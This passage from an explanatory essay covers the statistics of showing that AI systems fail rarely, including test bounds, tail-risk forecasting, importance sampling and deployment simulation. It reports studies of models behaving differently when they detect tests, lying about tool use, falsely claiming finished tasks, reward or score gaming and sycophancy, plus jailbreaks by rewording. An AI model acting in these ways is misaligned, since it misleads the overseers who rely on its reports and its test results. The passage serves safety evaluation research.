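When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours has even odds of running cleanly for another 1,000. The formula also works for messages. After 100,000 clean tests, there are even odds that the next 100,000 messages will all be clean, and the imagined assistant answers that many in under nine seconds. The assistant's chance of running for a full day without a failure is about one in 10,000.

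Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that real observers have prior opinions, so they also worked out how strong those opinions would have to be. In one of their examples, an engineer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The engineer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test began, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

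A strong prior opinion might come from the developer's record. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their targets, a standard formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so, which leaves an 8.3% chance that it falls short. If a product that falls short fails once in a million messages and a good one once in a billion, even the worse product has a 90% chance of passing 100,000 tests, so a clean run reduces the 8.3% only to 7.6%. The failure rates are invented, but they illustrate why Littlewood and Strigini expected no dramatic improvement from combining a good record with a clean test, since both are weak evidence that failures are very rare.

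In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited a paper they had written some twenty years earlier and found that its basic message still held. The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. They rejected a common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They also said they would now put more emphasis on confidence, since a claimed failure rate means little without a stated level of confidence in it.

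By then, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now about whether the test equipment and the method of judging answers were reliable. This applies even more to language models. Butler and Finelli had allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once without waiting for users. Three billion test messages would be expensive, but a company that answers a billion a day could probably run them. Producing three billion realistic questions and grading the answers is much harder. A person grading one answer a minute around the clock would need 5,700 years.

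Self-driving cars made this problem more widely known. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

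That calculation covers the easier case, in which nobody dies during testing. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, testers would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. If it were only 5% lower, they would need 215 billion miles. Safer cars are harder to assess because they have fewer accidents to count.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. That distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's smallest figure, but the cars covered it while already in service, and Quartz (2026) noted that they drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

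### If the assumptions are wrong

The arithmetic so far has assumed independent tests. But people often write test questions from templates, so 25 questions may be variants of one, and an assistant that handles the first will probably handle the rest. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a correction from survey statistics that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. For 25 questions and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A clean run of 100,000 tests then counts as roughly 29,000 independent tests, and the ceiling rises from 30,000 failures a day to 102,000. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but ignoring such clusters makes a system look safer than the evidence warrants.

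It can even be unclear what a developer has counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five answers to each prompt, so nobody can calculate from this count the share of answers that were harmful, which is the figure that matters to users.

How much a clean test record proves about an agent depends partly on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails every time. If a failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can conclude with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is below 1%. If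 the agent keeps its progress, they can conclude this for only ten attempts. A tester who wrongly assumes that the agent starts again from the beginning will overstate its safety. Both figures also assume that the agent does no better in real use than from the prepared starting points, which the test cannot establish.

If the test questions are harder than real ones, a clean record understates the assistant's safety. But if they leave out a kind of message that makes up 1% of traffic, the assistant could fail on every such message, 10 million times a day, no matter how many tests it passed.

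A model judge that catches only 80% of dangerous answers makes the assistant look safer than it is. To correct for this, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), or from 30,000 failures a day to 37,500. That correction is small if the 80% is right. But dangerous answers are rare, so the developer may have few real ones to test the judge on, and planted ones may be easier to spot than real ones.

False alarms make the assistant look too dangerous. If the judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, even a perfect assistant will collect about 100 flags in 100,000 tests. People can recheck those 100 by hand. The alternative is to correct for them statistically, and Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relation:

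judged failure rate = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true failure rate

They estimate the judge's two rates from a small set of human-labelled answers and allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. Without this step, a test can certify an unsafe model more often than its stated error rate permits. Their example uses 100 labelled answers and tests whether a model fails less than 25% of the time.

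The method is much less practical for rare failures. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a catch rate of 80%, the judge would flag 0.1% of a perfect assistant's answers and 0.1008% of the answers from an assistant that fails as often as the painkiller claim allows. To measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough to tell the two apart, people would need to label around 40 million good answers, which is far more work than rechecking the flagged ones.

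Finally, a test record applies only to the version of the model that was tested. An update may make the model more or less safe, so the old record may understate or overstate the new version's safety. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, so even a model repaired in response to a failure needs a new long period of running without failures. A developer who fixes a failure and keeps adding to the earlier total is assuming that the fix broke nothing. A developer who repairs the model until it passes the same 2,000 questions is guaranteed a clean record, which will make the model look safer than it is.

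### Which failures need this much proof

Most of an assistant's failures are mild, such as giving the wrong year for a film or putting too much salt in a recipe, and keeping them at a tolerable level doesn't require three billion tests. A developer who accepts an error rate of one in 1,000 needs only 3,000 tests without an error, or can tolerate some errors in a larger sample and estimate the rate directly.

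Kalra and Paddock's figures support this reply. A fleet needs 275 million clean miles to show that it matches the human death rate, but only 3.9 million for the rate of reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Kaur also defends ordinary safety tests on these grounds. A model that produces some harm in 1% of its answers has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent prompts, and seven of the eight test suites Kaur examined have at least that many prompts. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers, the same standard requires about 30,000 prompts, but the longest suite had 2,100.

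The reply holds for errors that affect one person at a time and that users notice and can correct. It is weaker when many people receive the same small error at once, such as a wrong tax deadline the week before taxes are due. The severity of an error can also depend on the reader. A dose slightly above the maximum may be harmless to most adults but seriously harm someone with liver disease, and the grader sees the same sentence in both cases.

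The reply fails for severe harms, although a narrower claim can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose overdose advice appears only in conversations about painkillers, which make up a million messages a day. The developer can then show that it occurs less than once a day with three million clean tests instead of three billion. This assumes that the assistant never recommends an overdose while discussing something else, such as a hangover or a sick dog. For a harm that should happen less than once a century, even a narrow claim would take three centuries' worth of the relevant messages. A developer who has seen no failures can estimate such rates only by extrapolating beyond the test results.

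Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software to that degree. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let assessors assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. For the email agent, ordinary code that blocks unapproved addresses can be the separate mechanism. But a parent who asks the public assistant about a dose at two in the morning may have no second safeguard.

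## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

When a developer asks the painkiller assistant 2,000 questions once each and gets 2,000 safe answers, the results don't show which questions are riskier than others. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer the next time. One of the 2,000 questions might lead to an overdose once in 50 attempts and another once in a trillion, but both will most likely pass a single attempt.

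The elicitation probability of an input is the chance that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. A system's failure rate is the average of these probabilities over all the messages that users send, and the same average can arise in very different ways. Suppose the assistant recommends an overdose in one answer in 100,000. Every question might carry that small risk, or the assistant might be safe on 999 questions in 1,000 and fail 1% of the time on the remaining one. In the second case, about two of the developer's 2,000 questions are dangerous, but if the developer asks each question once, there is a 98% chance that no answer will recommend an overdose. Asking those two questions 500 times each would produce about ten overdose recommendations.

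The developer doesn't know in advance which two to repeat, and repeating all 2,000 would mean grading a million answers. For some failures, the developer can calculate the probability directly instead. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Multiplying these probabilities along a given sentence gives the chance that the model will write exactly that sentence, even if the chance is one in a trillion. But the calculation covers only the sentence that the developer thought of, so the result for "take twelve tablets" doesn't include the chance of "you can have a dozen".

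### The same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests from a public test set, without any jailbreak (wording designed to defeat the safeguards). They first collected one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most probable next token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness.

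| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request even if 9,999 of the answers were refusals, so it is not a failure rate. It does show that a single refusal is weak evidence about the next attempt. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on a single attempt but were ten percentage points apart after repeated attempts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in their expected failures at scale.

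A model judge graded the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of the requests even for a model that never failed. Its error rate must have been lower than that on Olmo-3-7B, where it marked fewer than a fifth of the requests, but it could have been higher on the other four models. All five are also small open-weight models, so the percentages are poor evidence about the much larger systems behind commercial assistants.

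### From the ten highest scores to a forecast

A developer may know the elicitation probability of each of 2,000 test questions, but the assistant receives a million questions about painkillers a day. The highest elicitation probability among the million will probably be higher than the highest among the 2,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast how much higher.

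They start with a test set of, say, 1,000 queries from the same source as those that will arrive in use, and compute the elicitation probability p of each. They then convert each probability to a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and separates probabilities such as 0.000001 and 0.0001, which would look almost identical on an ordinary scale. It can take any value, positive or negative, so a line on this scale can continue indefinitely without reaching a probability above 1.

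Next they take the ten highest scores. The highest of 1,000 marks roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest marks the level that one in 100 reaches. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, near the top,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

and they find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten points. Fewer queries reach higher scores, so a is negative.

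The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and other maxima. The largest values from many kinds of distribution settle into one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the tail is straight in this sense. Jones and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect that pattern here, by analogy with the regular way models improve with more training, but the stronger evidence is that the line often fits the data.

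To make a forecast, they need the score that only one query in n exceeds. At that score S = 1/n, and log(1/n) is −log n, so

−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

The last step is to turn the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose that the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.000001 and the one-in-1,000 query has 0.0001. To keep the arithmetic short, the line here goes through just these two points:

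| Query | Elicitation probability | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.000001 | 13.82 | −2.63 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.0001 | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| One in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.002 | 6.14 | −1.81 |
| One in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 | 4.09 | −1.41 |

The line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For n = 100,000, log n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41, which is a probability of about 1.7%. The third column gives a quicker way to calculate this, since −log p falls by a third with every tenfold increase in queries. The formula in the original paper has a misprint, log n − b instead of log n + b. The misprinted version doesn't follow from the preceding line of the paper's derivation, and it would change the 1.7% to 99.6%.

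Trying each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have revealed no failures, because even the worst of them fails only once in 10,000 attempts. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that fails about once in 60 attempts. If these were painkiller questions and the line continued to one million queries, the worst question in a million would fail about 6.5% of the time, and the assistant would receive about one such question a day.

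A developer can also use the same line to estimate what share of queries will fail more than half the time, or the chance that at least one of n queries, each answered once, will produce a failure. Jones and colleagues found that this combined chance can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous, because many small risks add up.

### How close the forecasts came

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to answer each query with one particular harmful sentence, then used a small subset of the queries to forecast the highest probability in a larger subset. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

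Across all test-set sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, and the average miss was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The average miss fell from about 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Some large misses matter little because many of the probabilities were tiny. For example, forecasting one in a billion when the truth is one in ten million misses by a factor of 100, but neither risk matters much in a deployment of 90,000 queries.

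Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a system that isn't ready. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of grading such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, whereas comparing methods by average error alone treats both as equally bad.

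Whether a model produces one particular sentence is a crude measure of harm, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In this test, the forecasts were off by an average factor of only 1.5. When no test query failed more than half the time but a later one did, the forecast correctly predicted this 75% of the time.

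Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasts on ordinary use, with 100,000 sets of system instructions for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields. Each assistant answered two-option questions about whether to gain power or avoid being switched off. The forecasts of the worst case were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for forecasts based on a bell curve. But such answers are weak evidence about what an agent would do, as the researchers acknowledge.

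None of these forecasts covered more than 1,000 times as many queries as the test set. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means covering a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, and the extra distance does look modest on a logarithmic scale, but checking would require billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas in real use people find new purposes for a model and attackers adapt to it.

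### Sampling from a model that fails more often

An accurate forecast requires accurate elicitation probabilities. If a model gives a harmful answer to a question once in 10,000 attempts, a developer who samples 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones and may record the probability as zero. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, to get a good estimate from about 500 samples.

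They take the samples from an altered copy of the model that fails much more often, and then correct for the alteration. The correction is possible because both models assign a probability to any given answer. If x₁ to x_k are the sampled answers, P(x) is the probability of an answer under the original model and Q(x) its probability under the copy, then

estimated elicitation probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

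where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose the copy gives 250 harmful answers out of 500, and each of them is 5,000 times less likely under the original. Each then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Together they make 0.05 of a failure in 500 samples, or one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of sampling 10,000 answers directly. The two generally agreed, although the estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for invented facts and flattery, two failures that can occur without ill intent from the user. It reduced the number of samples most when the failure was rarest. The method requires access to the model's weights, so most deployers and outside testers can't use it.

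Because the estimates now took less computation, the researchers could study how rewording a request affects the answer. They had another model reword each of 309 requests in 25 harmless-looking ways, without trying to get around the safeguards. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the most dangerous of the 25 rewordings. A developer who tests one wording of a painkiller question has therefore learned little about how the assistant will answer a parent who words it differently.

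Angell and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They measured a random 30% of the rewordings and accurately predicted the worst risk among the other 70%. The result is encouraging, but the task was easier than it may seem. Each request had 25 versions divided at random, so nearly every request had some in both groups, and the predictions were about new wordings of familiar requests.

Importance sampling can also go wrong if the altered copy fails in different ways from the original. A reader's comment on a post by Pernice and Aranguri (2026), *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, gives an example. Suppose the original model calls a user a numbskull once in a million answers and a buffoon once in 100,000, while the altered copy uses "numbskull" all the time and "buffoon" almost never. If no "buffoon" turns up in the copy's samples, insults will look about ten times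 rarer than they are. If one does, the correction gives it an enormous weight and the estimate jumps. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the copy produces plenty of failures.

Pernice and Aranguri's own method blends the predictions of the original model and a less safe version in varying proportions. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the original. In their test on one small model, the method was as good as direct sampling at identifying requests that would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts, and it used up to 30 times fewer samples. It also beat importance sampling, although their importance sampling used the less safe version without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues had found to reduce the error. The numbskull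 problem applies to blends too, since the comment that raised it was about this method.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, which removes the risk that an altered copy fails differently. Partway through the answers, the method shifts sampling towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in a failure. It therefore depends on recognising a bad answer from its opening words.

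### A kind of failure missing from the test set

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares its forecasting method to taking a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and working out how cold it is further down. The method's main weakness is that the pattern seen in tests may not hold for rarer failures, just as shallow readings would not reveal a hot spring on the lake bed.

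Suppose one painkiller question in 10,000 is about a brand name used for different strengths in two countries, and the assistant recommends an overdose in half of these cases. A test set of 2,000 questions has an 82% chance of containing no such question. Even if the scores on the other questions fit a straight line perfectly and the forecast is reassuring, the assistant would recommend 50 overdoses a day, five times the limit in the safety claim.

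*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies where the errors in these forecasts come from. Some of the error is noise from fitting a line to only ten points. On average, this noise pushes the forecast up, because the usual way of placing the points makes the line too steep. Even if the true tail is straight, the average forecast for 100 times as many queries as the test set would be right for 460 times as many. This probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates in only about a third of cases.

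The forecast is too low if the scores of rarer queries rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off. A kind of failure that occurs in use but is missing from the test set always biases the forecast downward, and there is no limit to the size of that bias.

The conference abstract, under the earlier title *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, calls the tendency to forecast too high "the safety-favorable direction". The newer version is rightly more careful. It points out that the size of the overestimate depends on the number of points, how far the forecast extrapolates and the shape of the tail, so a developer can't rely on it as a safety margin.

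Schwarzer and Niekum also found large underestimates on prompts written by real people. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, with up to 32 billion weights, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

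Those forecasts started from only 44 prompts, far fewer than a serious developer would use. In a separate analysis, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast from 5,000 WildChat prompts to 50,000, and the average forecast was too high for four of the five measures they examined, including toxicity. For the probability of a harmful word, the forecasts went from too low on average to too high as the test set grew. So a forecast from a small test set can be far too low, and a developer can't tell from the ten points alone whether it is.

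### Training the model to suit the forecast

A better formula won't help if the model's answers to common questions contain no information about its answers to rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They take a large set of inputs that includes rare ones, and split it at random into a small test set and a large set that represents deployment. They use the model's answers on the test set to forecast its failures on the large set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error. Then they split the inputs again and repeat the process.

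Without further restrictions, this can make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one such run, the average squared error of the forecast fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version therefore ignores any adjustment aimed at making an input riskier.

The test used a game in which the system instructions contain a password that the model must never reveal, and users try to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment of 891 prompts usually had at least one. On a small model, the training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training lowered the risk of a leak by about as much, but it reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

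The other results were less impressive. For an agent that had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, ordinary training improved the forecast as much as the new method did. The new method did better only after a further statistical correction. The first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts damaged the models so badly that most of their replies consisted of asterisks. A gentler version left the model able to answer normally and cut the squared error to about a third.

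The training can also make the measurement it relies on less reliable. The score in the password game covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could improve its score by revealing the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a mid-sized model before and after training. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterward.

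The remedy requires examples of the rare failure, so it can't help with a failure that nobody has thought of. It can help a developer who knows about the confusing brand name and can collect enough questions about it for training, but will later have to make forecasts from test sets too small to include any such questions. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the remedy only on new examples of the kinds of input they had trained on, and only with models of up to eight billion weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of possible inputs is too large to search thoroughly for catastrophic behaviour, and calls for methods that can estimate the risk without first finding an input that triggers it.

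### Testing a model through its answers alone

A hospital that rents a model cannot make an altered copy of it and may not be able to see the probabilities behind its answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) describes a way to estimate rare behaviour by sending prompts and reading the replies.

They measured how often a model writes an extremely long answer, which costs money and computing time. They begin with a fixed recipe that turns random numbers into prompts, and send 1,000 of these to the model. They keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers and make small random changes to the numbers behind them. If a changed prompt still gets an answer long enough for the top tenth, it replaces the old one. This builds up a new set of 1,000 drawn entirely from the worst tenth of prompts. The worst tenth of that set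 represents the worst hundredth of the original, and so on. If it takes m sets to reach the target length,

estimated probability = 0.1^(m−1) × share of the last set that reaches the target

For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the cutoffs were 492, then 1,022, then 2,243 tokens. In the fourth set, about 23% of answers reached the target of 6,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about one prompt in 4,300. Producing this estimate took 3,700 prompts. The same number of independent random prompts would have produced about one answer that reached the target. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, about 1.3% of prompts led to answers of 20,000 tokens or more.

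In four cases where the behaviour was common enough to measure by direct sampling, the average of five runs agreed with that measurement. Eshra and colleagues do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

The method needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, so testers can tell which answers are closer to a failure. Length is ideal, and overdoses might work too if testers graded each answer by the daily dose it recommended. The method would be harder to apply to a model that either refuses a request outright or complies in full, because all the refusals would look equally safe and testers couldn't pick out the worst tenth to keep.

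The estimates also depend heavily on the method for generating prompts, which uses another language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into text. The prompts are so unlike ordinary messages that the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the starting prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Eshra and colleagues switched to a different vocabulary, some estimates changed by a factor of up to 100. They present their figures as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. To estimate how often the assistant recommends an overdose, a developer would have to start from the questions that people with a headache or a feverish child actually type.

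## Making tests resemble real use

A developer writing test questions about painkillers will tend to include the drug, the strength and the patient's age, but a tired parent may leave out all three. If the assistant handles complete questions better, its test results overstate its safety. Researchers use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it behaves in real use.

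Part of the gap between tests and real use comes from the test questions. Bengio and colleagues note that many benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, are multiple-choice, which lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Small changes in wording can also change how a model responds, and researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

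Safety testers also choose many questions because they are hard. This helps them find weaknesses but is a poor guide to how often failures will occur. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, report figures from the company in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. One of the company's test sets, Challenging Prompts, consists of real messages that made earlier models misbehave. On its questions about non-violent crime, the share of unsafe answers fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to 0.0% with GPT-5.4. In ordinary use, the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

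Most tests are also short. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper from Hippocratic AI, points out that medical benchmarks typically score one answer to one self-contained question. The company makes automated telephone agents for health services, and its calls to patients who have just left hospital often run to more than 60 turns. Patients may contradict on turn 40 what they said on turn five. Some harms take months to develop. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives the examples of emotional dependence on a chatbot and the gradual loss of a skill, and argues that grading fixed content before release cannot detect them even in principle. A grader who sees one reply cannot tell whether it comes from the user's first conversation or the three-hundredth.

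Users also change their habits. Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rates of various kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI also adjusted its system instructions during those months, so changes in users' habits were not the only possible cause.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell it is being tested, can widen the gap further if the model behaves better when it notices a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It recognised 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests, mostly by obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, many of them from people trying out the model or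 doing schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested unprompted. In two groups of tests for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested for such behaviour in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. An automated monitor also judged that these thoughts influenced the model's decisions more often in the tests than in simulated everyday use.

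### A friendlier tone and 307,000 phone calls

Bengio and colleagues cite two studies as evidence of the gap, and both look somewhat different in the original.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations and rewrote the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on these rewritten conversations. Then they gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

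The average increase in errors from training models to be warm was mostly below the 10 to 30 percentage points given in the paper's abstract. On plainly worded questions, it was 7.4 points overall and ranged from 4.9 to 8.6 points by subject. It reached 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of a user asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models will call this a hoax, but a warm one may describe coughing as "an interesting response".

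The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, though the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. When the researchers trained two of the models to sound cold instead, errors rose by at most three points and in some conditions fell by as much as 13, so the warmth seems to be the cause, not the retraining itself.

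Ibrahim and colleagues found the warm models' errors without deploying the models, using questions from existing test sets. They found more errors when they added a sentence about the user's feelings or beliefs. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment, but a developer could have found these errors the same way before release. Deployers need such tests too, because just instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar effect, though it was weaker and less consistent.

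Bengio and colleagues report that in the other study, a medical one, models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, comes from Hippocratic AI and is about a telephone agent for patient education, follow-up calls and administration. The company had 6,234 American nurses and doctors evaluate more than 307,000 calls. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* describes these calls as testing by clinicians before deployment, so "real interactions" is misleading if it suggests calls with patients.

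Across four versions of the system, the share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% to 99.38%. The share of advice that raised concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% before falling to 0.00%. Because that last figure is rounded to two decimal places, the true rate could still be almost one call in 20,000. At that rate, the imagined assistant would give about 50 dangerous answers a day among its million messages about painkillers. The company that sells the system ran the study. Even so, the results are better evidence for the value of long, expensive testing by people who know the subject than for a gap between tests and use.

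Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* describes a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK that shows the gap more directly. Participants read ten medical scenarios, identified a relevant condition and chose what to do, such as going to hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%, no better than the control group. In 30 conversations that the researchers read, people often left out important information or got it wrong, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

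All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But rewording the scenarios would not have closed this gap, because the tests left out the person who has to describe the symptoms.

### Replaying past conversations

The strongest answer so far is to take the test questions from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method called Deployment Simulation, which works as follows:

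1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model and removes names and account details. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the old reply and everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A model judge with fixed instructions counts the kinds already on the list. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast.
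5. After release, the same judge grades real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the results with the forecast.

Because the same judge is used before and after release, some of its mistakes cancel out. If it misses a fifth of dangerous answers both times, the forecast can still look accurate. The developer therefore has to check the judge's reliability separately.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. More than half date from after the release of GPT-5.4, and the team used these to check the forecasts. It tracked 20 behaviours, including hate speech, encouragement of emotional dependence, and false claims to have finished a task.

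For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a prediction to fit the outcome. It filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. For the earlier models, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

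### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times. If a behaviour really occurs in ten replies per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
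| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting facts the model had doubted as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

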